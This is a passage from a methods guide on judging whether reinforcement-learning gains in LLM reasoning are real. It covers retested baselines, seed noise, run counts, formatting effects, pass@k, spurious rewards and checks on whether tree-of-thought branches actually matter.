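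### Published gains after retesting

Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested models that other teams had improved with reinforcement learning. They used ten evaluation seeds for the small tests and three for the larger ones, with settings tuned for each model. These are some of the results for models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from R1's outputs:

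| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found almost none of the 10–15% gains that the Open-RS developers had reported on several tests. They conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly.

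They may be slightly too strict. One of their graphs compares the average gains with the spread of single runs of the starting model, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. STILL-3's lead of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 has a standard error of about 2.3 from evaluation noise, so lucky answers are unlikely to explain it. It led by only 1.7 points on the 2025 problems, though, so the training may have suited the 2024 questions in particular.

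Reinforcement learning raised scores more for models without previous reasoning training. A recipe called Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3 to 79.4 on MATH500 and from 20.7 to 28.0 on AIME 2024, but only from 8.7 to 8.8 on AIME 2025.

All these results describe single released models. Ten evaluation seeds can show whether DeepScaleR is better than its starting model, but not whether a second training run with the same recipe would work as well.

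### Baselines that score too low

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examines the starting models' scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. These include one that trained on a single example, three that rewarded a model's own confidence, and *Spurious Rewards*, which reported large gains even from random rewards. In most of the seven, the starting model's reported score was well below the figures that its developers or independent testers had published. In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested.

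In *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at about 49% on MATH500. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model. Using the higher baseline removes about 15 points from every gain:

| Reward during training | Reported gain | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| The model's majority answer | 26.5 | 11.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 9.3 |
| Correct answer to one example | 24.4 | 9.1 |
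| Random | 21.4 | 6.1 |
| Answer format only | 16.4 | 1.1 |

The last column assumes that only the starting model's score was wrong. A reader commenting on the version posted to the forum LessWrong objected that a better test procedure might add 15 points to the trained models too. Chandak and colleagues agreed that retesting every model the same way would be ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained weights. They also cited two other papers that had measured about 64% for the starting model. The reader came to see the critique as showing that the papers had too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false. That seems to me the right standard for the baseline in any such paper.

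Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, trace such conflicting findings to how well the starting model already suits the task.

Three faults account for many low baselines, and the first is using the wrong prompt template. Base models such as Qwen2.5-Math can do better without a template, as described earlier, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions lose accuracy without their usual chat template. Using the same template for every arm can therefore put one of them at a disadvantage. Differences in testing may also explain the two conflicting baselines published for *Parallel-R1*.

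A short token limit can also inflate a gain. Gkountouras and colleagues tested a model before and after 180 steps of GRPO training with responses limited to 3,072 tokens. With a test limit of 4,608 tokens, the AMC score rose from 66.0 to 79.6, a gain of 13.6 points. With a test limit of 3,072, it rose from 57.3 to 74.9, a gain of 17.6. The lower limit reduced the score more before GRPO than after, probably because the model had not yet been trained to finish within it.

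Strict answer parsing has a similar effect. The Greek-trained Qwen model of Kirouane and Petrocheilos scored 83.3 on mathematics, against 92.9 for the original, but it left out the requested answer line in 18% of its responses. Among responses that included the line, the two models scored 95.8 and 96.0, though this comparison overcorrects if the model tends to omit the line on harder questions. Reinforcement learning later cut the share of missing lines across the whole Greek test from 24% to 2.5%, which anyone who saw only the accuracy could easily mistake for better reasoning.

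A low baseline inflates the gain from the whole recipe more than the lead over a continued-training control, because the control also learns the prompt, the limit and the answer format. To protect both comparisons, the team should:

- choose the prompt and sampling settings for each arm on validation questions
- check the starting model's score against published figures, and explain any large gap
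- use a parser that accepts equivalent answers, and read a sample of the responses it marks wrong
- report the share of responses in each arm that hit the token limit or had no readable answer
- train one extra copy with a reward for format alone, to see how much of the gain that explains

### Fixing the number of runs in advance

A team that keeps adding seeds until its method looks better will eventually succeed by chance. It should settle the following before the main runs begin:

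1. **The comparison.** Name one main result, such as the tree-trained model's lead over the chain-trained control, averaged over listed tests at a stated token budget. The tests need enough questions. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a ranking from 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500.
2. **The smallest effect worth detecting.** This depends on what the new paradigm costs. If doubling the control's training adds two points, a one-point gain from trees may not justify a cold-start dataset and longer answers.
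3. **The training noise.** Train the control several times, including its cold start, and test each copy more than once to separate the two kinds of noise. Since a few runs give a poor estimate, plan with a figure somewhat above the measured one.
4. **The answers per question.** Sample enough to bring evaluation noise below half the training noise. It then adds at most 12% to the total standard deviation, and further computation is better spent on training runs.
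5. **The number of runs.** For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect Δ when runs vary by σ, each arm needs about 16 × (σ / Δ)² + 1 runs.

| Variation between runs | To detect 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 points | 64 | 17 | 8 |
| 4 points | about 250 | 64 | 29 |

A *Parallel-R1* run takes three and a half days on an eight-processor machine, so training each of two arms three times would occupy the machine for three weeks, and eight runs per arm would take eight weeks. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they needed about 40 runs per arm to detect a 3.2-point effect with 90% probability, but they lacked the resources to run them. They did establish a 6.9-point difference by pooling 15 separately trained models. A team in the same position could pool runs, use a smaller model or try to detect only larger effects.

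The plan should also state how the team will treat crashed runs and how it will interpret the final interval. Suppose the smallest effect worth having is 3 points and the margin is ±2.3 points. A lead of 4 points would then be good evidence that trees help, although the true gain might be under 3 points. A lead of 0.5 points would rule out a gain of 3 points. With a lead of 2 points, there could be no effect or a worthwhile one, so the team should report the result as inconclusive.

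## What a matched comparison leaves unexplained

Suppose a tree-trained model beats its chain-trained control by three points, with equal budgets for training and testing and enough runs to rule out luck. Extra training is then a poor explanation, but several others remain, and each needs its own test. The tree-trained model may only have learned to put its answers where the grading program reads them. It may solve the same questions as the control, but more often. Almost any training signal might have produced the gain, or the "trees" might be chains with extra tags.

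### Better answers or better formatting

A model's score can rise just because it stops leaving out the requested answer line. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) call the real gain in reasoning "latent improvement" and derive a lower bound for it.

They call a response well formed if the program can extract an answer, correct if the reasoning behind it is right, and accurate if it is both. They assume that a well-formed response is at least as likely to be correct as an average one. This puts an upper limit on how good the model was before training:

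P(correct) ≤ P(accurate) / P(well formed)

The improvement is then at least

P(accurate after) − P(accurate before) / P(well formed before)

In an invented example, training raises accuracy from 0.30 to 0.50, and 75% of the answers before training were well formed. The model's reasoning before training was correct at most 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40 of the time, so at least 0.10 of the 0.20 gain comes from better reasoning rather than better formatting.

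The assumption is reasonable if most unreadable responses ran out of tokens on hard questions, but not if the model tends to omit the box on easy ones. If 60% of the unreadable responses in the example were correct, the model started at 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.45, and only 0.05 of the gain is certain. Hübotter and colleagues add that extraction must be strict. A program that picks up stray numbers counts too many responses as well formed, which makes the improvement look larger than it is.

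The same formula can compare two trained models, with the control in place of the untrained model. If the tree-of-thought model scores 63%, the chain-of-thought control scores 60%, and 96% of the control's responses are well formed, the control's reasoning could be correct up to 62.5% of the time (0.60/0.96). Only half a percentage point of the three-point lead is then certain to come from better answers.

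A team that has saved its models' responses can also regrade them with a different program. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) did this for four seven-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning and tested on multiple-choice questions, mostly in other subjects. Publicly available grading programs, most of which look first for a letter in a box, measured an average gain of 22.5 points. A program that also accepted answers stated in the text measured a gain of only 4.0 points on the same responses, so 82% of the original gain came from formatting. Before reinforcement learning, the models had often written something like "The correct answer is B", while the trained models put the B in a box.

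The share of the gain that formatting explains varies a lot between models and tests. It was only about 2% for a pair of models with 32 billion weights, and almost none on two mathematics tests where both trained and untrained models boxed nearly every answer. The second program can also miss answers. On one set of responses, the measured gain was 30.6 points with programs that read only the box, 9.8 with Lyu's program, and 1.0 with another program that accepted letters in the text.

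Trees need particular care because they can contain several candidate answers. A lenient program might take an answer from a branch the model dropped. The team should therefore read a sample of the responses on which two programs disagree.

### More reliable answers or newly solvable questions

A model can improve its average score without solving any question it could not solve before. To check for this, researchers compare pass@k, the chance of solving a question within k attempts, at a large k. If a model solves a question with probability p per attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

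In an invented example, training makes one question much easier for a model and another impossible:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, before training | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One attempt, after training | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 256 attempts, before training | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 256 attempts, after training | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real training. Over one run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell. On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models did better than their starting models with a few attempts, but the starting models overtook them with more, usually tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about nine points higher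 than its trained version at 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's responses to the grade-school questions it solved least often, and found at least one response with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 questions. The starting model was also already quite likely to write the responses that the trained model gave to two competition problems. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already reach.

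Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed well above its starting model as the number of attempts grew. So if a method such as tree-of-thought has a cold start on a teacher's examples and solves more questions at large k, the gain may come from those examples.

Later work disputes how general the limit is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to get stuck on questions with no correct rollouts, but argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome this. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on practice problems chosen for their relevance to each test, and its pass@8 on the 2025 AIME rose from 40% to 62%. The pass@8 gain alone fits the findings of Yue and colleagues, whose trained models also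 led at small k, but Hübotter and colleagues report gains at larger k too, averaged over their benchmarks.

Yue and colleagues increased the rollouts per question from 8 to 32, which helped slightly, but the trained model still did not overtake its starting model. They leave open whether much larger runs would change that. So a fall in pass@256 is common in runs of this size, but it doesn't necessarily happen in all reinforcement learning.

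To find out whether trees make new questions solvable, a team can compare pass@k for its two trained arms. Both arms should use the same total number of tokens, such as 128 trees of 6,000 tokens against 256 chains of 3,000. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. An arm that varies its answers more will tend to solve more problems by luck, so someone should read the reasoning on questions that only one arm solves.

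### Putting one model's choices into another's output

Another way to learn what training added is to transfer a few of the trained model's choices to the untrained model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, published in October 2026, Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy trained by GRPO, on 120 AIME problems. The two models work on the same response, one token at a time:

1. Each model calculates its most likely next token.
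2. If the two tokens are the same, the program samples the next token from the untrained model as usual.
3. If they differ, the program uses the trained model's token.

The program used the trained model's token only about 4% of the time, but recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1:

| Method | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.00 |
| Untrained model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23 |
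| Same opening, with the untrained model's own top token wherever the two differ | 14.74 |
| Trained model's token wherever the two differ | 18.44 |
| Trained model | 19.32 |

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and this one word recovered 35% of the gain. But most of the gain came from the trained model's later choices. When the program instead used the untrained model's top token at those points, the score rose by only 1.5 points beyond the effect of the opening.

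Reinforcement learning changes responses more than the small share of changed tokens suggests. That share, 4%, is about 250 tokens in an average response, and each one affects everything written after it. Responses with the borrowed tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly as long as the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the untrained model's 3,248.

The useful choices were also hard to imitate. In successful responses to problems that the untrained model had failed 16 times, three-quarters of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary rewordings. The trained model had learned when to check its work, and it often wrote "Wait" before doing so. Making the untrained model write "Wait" by a fixed rule, which could not reproduce that timing, lowered its score from 10.0 to 4.5.

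The study also complicates the pass@k evidence, because a trained model can make useful choices even if its own pass@256 has not improved. With 256 attempts, the untrained model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model has a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0 points, but its lead over the untrained model could still be chance (−0.3 to 10.7). The combination also runs both models for every token, so equal attempts don't mean equal compute.

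A team could adapt this test by inserting the tree-trained model's choices into the control's output. Tree tags would make the two models differ in many more places, so it would be better to start with a simpler version that forces the control to begin its responses the way the tree-trained model does. If that recovers most of the three points, a better prompt might replace much of the training.

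### Gains from almost any training signal

Some models improve on mathematics tests even when the reward has nothing to do with mathematics. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiments described earlier, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B nearly three-quarters as much as correct rewards did. The low baseline inflates both gains, but it doesn't explain why the two were so close.

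The results depended on the model family. General Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the rewards, including the one for wrong answers, although the smaller models gained less from random rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly showed no change or got worse with spurious rewards. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to a behavior they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a Python program and predicts its output without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its responses. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses containing code to 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the model's gain came from questions on which it switched from ordinary language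 to code.

They then made each model begin its response with "Let's solve this using Python", without any training:

| Model | Usual MATH-500 score | With the Python opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | 7.8 |

One sentence raised the first model's score by 15 points and lowered the others' scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports a similar effect for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4% with a single worked example in the prompt. Training on that example raised the score more.

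Researchers disagree about how a random reward can strengthen a habit. The February 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues attributes this effect to GRPO's clipping, which limits each update in proportion to a token's current probability. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Common habits therefore have more room to grow. In their experiments, runs with clipping improved, while runs without it got better or worse by chance.

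Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that this effect is too small to teach the model anything directly. They find that clipping makes a model's responses less varied, which doesn't by itself improve them. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so a quirk of Qwen2.5-Math can't be the whole explanation. But they cite another group that found no consistent gain from random rewards.

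Memorised test questions are another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with random and deliberately wrong rewards and argues that the affected benchmarks had leaked into Qwen's training data. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word or nearly so from the first 60% of their text, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On newly generated problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

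A continued-training control removes much of this problem, since the chain arm would benefit from the same habits and leaks. But tree training might strengthen a useful habit faster than chain training. To test this, the team can retrain both arms with random rewards. If trees still lead by three points, the advantage doesn't depend on learning which trees end in correct answers. The team should also use test questions written after the model's training data ended. On the 2025 AIME, which was new to the models that Shao and colleagues tested, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

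### Branching in name only

A response can use tree tags without exploring different lines of reasoning. Two branches might make the same calculation in different words, or the model might settle on an answer in the first branch and write others that don't affect it. The tree arm's accuracy can't reveal this, so the team has to examine the branches.

The simplest check is to count how many branches differ. Zhang and colleagues measured variety roughly, by counting the different openings (the first 300 characters) and the different final answers across 16 separate responses. Their trained model wrote only 3.2 different openings on average, against 15.6 for the untrained model, but it still gave 8.0 different answers, against 9.4. Counting different wordings can therefore suggest a much larger loss of variety than counting different results. For puzzles, a program can compare the states directly.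 In the Game of 24, two branches that leave the same numbers are the same branch, even if they are worded differently.

Even if the branches differ, they may not affect the answer. A direct test is to prevent the trained model from branching when it answers a question, for example by setting the probability of the tag that opens a second branch to zero. No published study seems to have done this for written trees. *ToTRL* comes close. It tested its tree-trained model with a chain prompt, which lowered the model's score, but changing the prompt changes more than the branching.

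Suppression forces the model into text unlike what it produced in training, and accuracy could fall for that reason alone, as it did when the fixed rule inserted "Wait". A less disruptive test is to let the model write all its branches, replace every branch after the first with a copy of the first, and then let the model finish. This keeps the tags and the approximate length but removes the alternatives, so if accuracy barely changes, the alternatives contributed little.

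Comparing responses that happen to contain branches with responses that don't is much less reliable. The most accurate *Parallel-R1* variant used parallel blocks in only 27.3% of its responses. If it uses them mainly on hard questions, those responses will look worse even if the blocks help.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports the nearest published experiment, which gave models shorter and shorter parts of their own reasoning and measured how much their answers changed. After reinforcement learning, the answer depended less on the written reasoning in 19 of 40 tasks. The same method would work for tree-of-thought if the reasoning were cut after each branch. If the final answer is usually settled after the first branch, the later branches at most check it.

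These tests show whether a finished model uses its branches. The sham arm described earlier tests whether a model needs real branches during training to reach the same score, so a thorough study would do both. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, separated structure from reward in a similar way. Their method rewards a model for matching an expert's solution one step at a time. Ordinary training on final answers averaged 24.5 on competition mathematics. Rewarding similarity to the whole solution gave 25.9, and rewarding it step by step gave 27.6. The steps therefore seem to account for 1.7 of the 3.1 points. (The seven scores listed for the step-by-step model average 26.9, not 27.6, which would reduce the effect of the steps to 1.0.)

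### When matching removes a real effect

A lead can overstate what trees contribute, but matching can also hide part of their contribution. Trees might help by making a model write more, so that it considers more options and gets more questions right. If the team then gives the chain arm the same number of tokens, it removes some of that advantage.

In an invented example, three arms all start from the same model:

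| Arm | Training steps | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 300 | 1 | 60 |
| Chain | 600 | 2 | 63 |
| Tree | 300 | 2 | 66 |

Trees lead chains by six points at equal steps and by three at equal compute. The six-point lead includes all the effects of switching to trees, including longer responses and the compute they use. The three-point lead is what remains when the chain arm uses the same amount of compute in its own way.

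Both answers are correct. The six-point lead matters more to a team that is short of checkable puzzles, and the three-point lead to one that is short of computation. A paper would be wrong to present the six points as a benefit of reasoning in trees that requires no extra computation, or to report the three points and say that the other three were never real.

The same choice comes up at test time. If the tree arm writes 6,000 tokens per question and the control writes 3,000, the team can report scores at both natural lengths and equal budgets. To see how much of the difference comes from length, it could also train a chain arm that writes 6,000 tokens, perhaps by asking it to check each step. If this arm matches the trees, length is enough to explain their advantage. Trees might still be a convenient way to make a model use those tokens well, since simply forcing it to continue often doesn't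 help.

Longer responses are not always more useful. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for the first sentence at which a program could extract the correct answer from a model's reasoning. During GRPO training, words associated with checking became more common both before and after that point. GRPO can reinforce pointless repetition in a successful response, just as it reinforces false starts. If the tree arm wastes more tokens this way, an equal-token comparison counts that waste against trees, even though a better training method might remove it. That is fair when judging the current recipe but less so when judging what trees could achieve.

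Matching responses by length after the test is a mistake. If a team compares only trees and chains that are, say, 3,000 tokens long, the trees will probably come from easier questions, because that length is short for a tree but typical for a chain. The trees would then look better than they are. The team should set equal budgets before the test and count every question, regardless of response length.

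### One model, one kind of task, one budget

Even a lead that survives all these tests has been shown only for the model, tasks and budget used. The choice of model may matter most. Random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but usually failed with Llama and OLMo, which is why Shao and colleagues advise testing new methods on more than one model family. Size can matter too, since formatting explained most of the gain in Lyu's smaller models and almost none in the two larger models. Most of the evidence on formatting, pass@k and random rewards comes from open models with 32 billion weights or fewer, and it may not hold for the much larger models that leading companies train.

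Results on one kind of task may not carry over to others. Hübotter and colleagues found that their models did best on the tasks they had been trained for and far worse on unrelated ones. A tree method that helps with Sudoku, where a wrong branch soon leads to a contradiction, might do little for a proof in which nothing signals the error. Learning curves can also cross, so one method's lead after 300 steps could grow or disappear after 3,000.

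The team can extend the comparison without new training by testing its existing models on new kinds of task, although this shows only whether the training transfers, not what tree training on those tasks would achieve. It can also test saved checkpoints to get results at smaller training budgets. Adding a second model family requires six new training runs, three for each arm. If the team can make only one extension, this is probably the one to choose. Without a second family, the team should name the model in its claim, reporting a three-point difference for Qwen3-8B on these puzzles and at this budget rather than for tree-of-thought in general.
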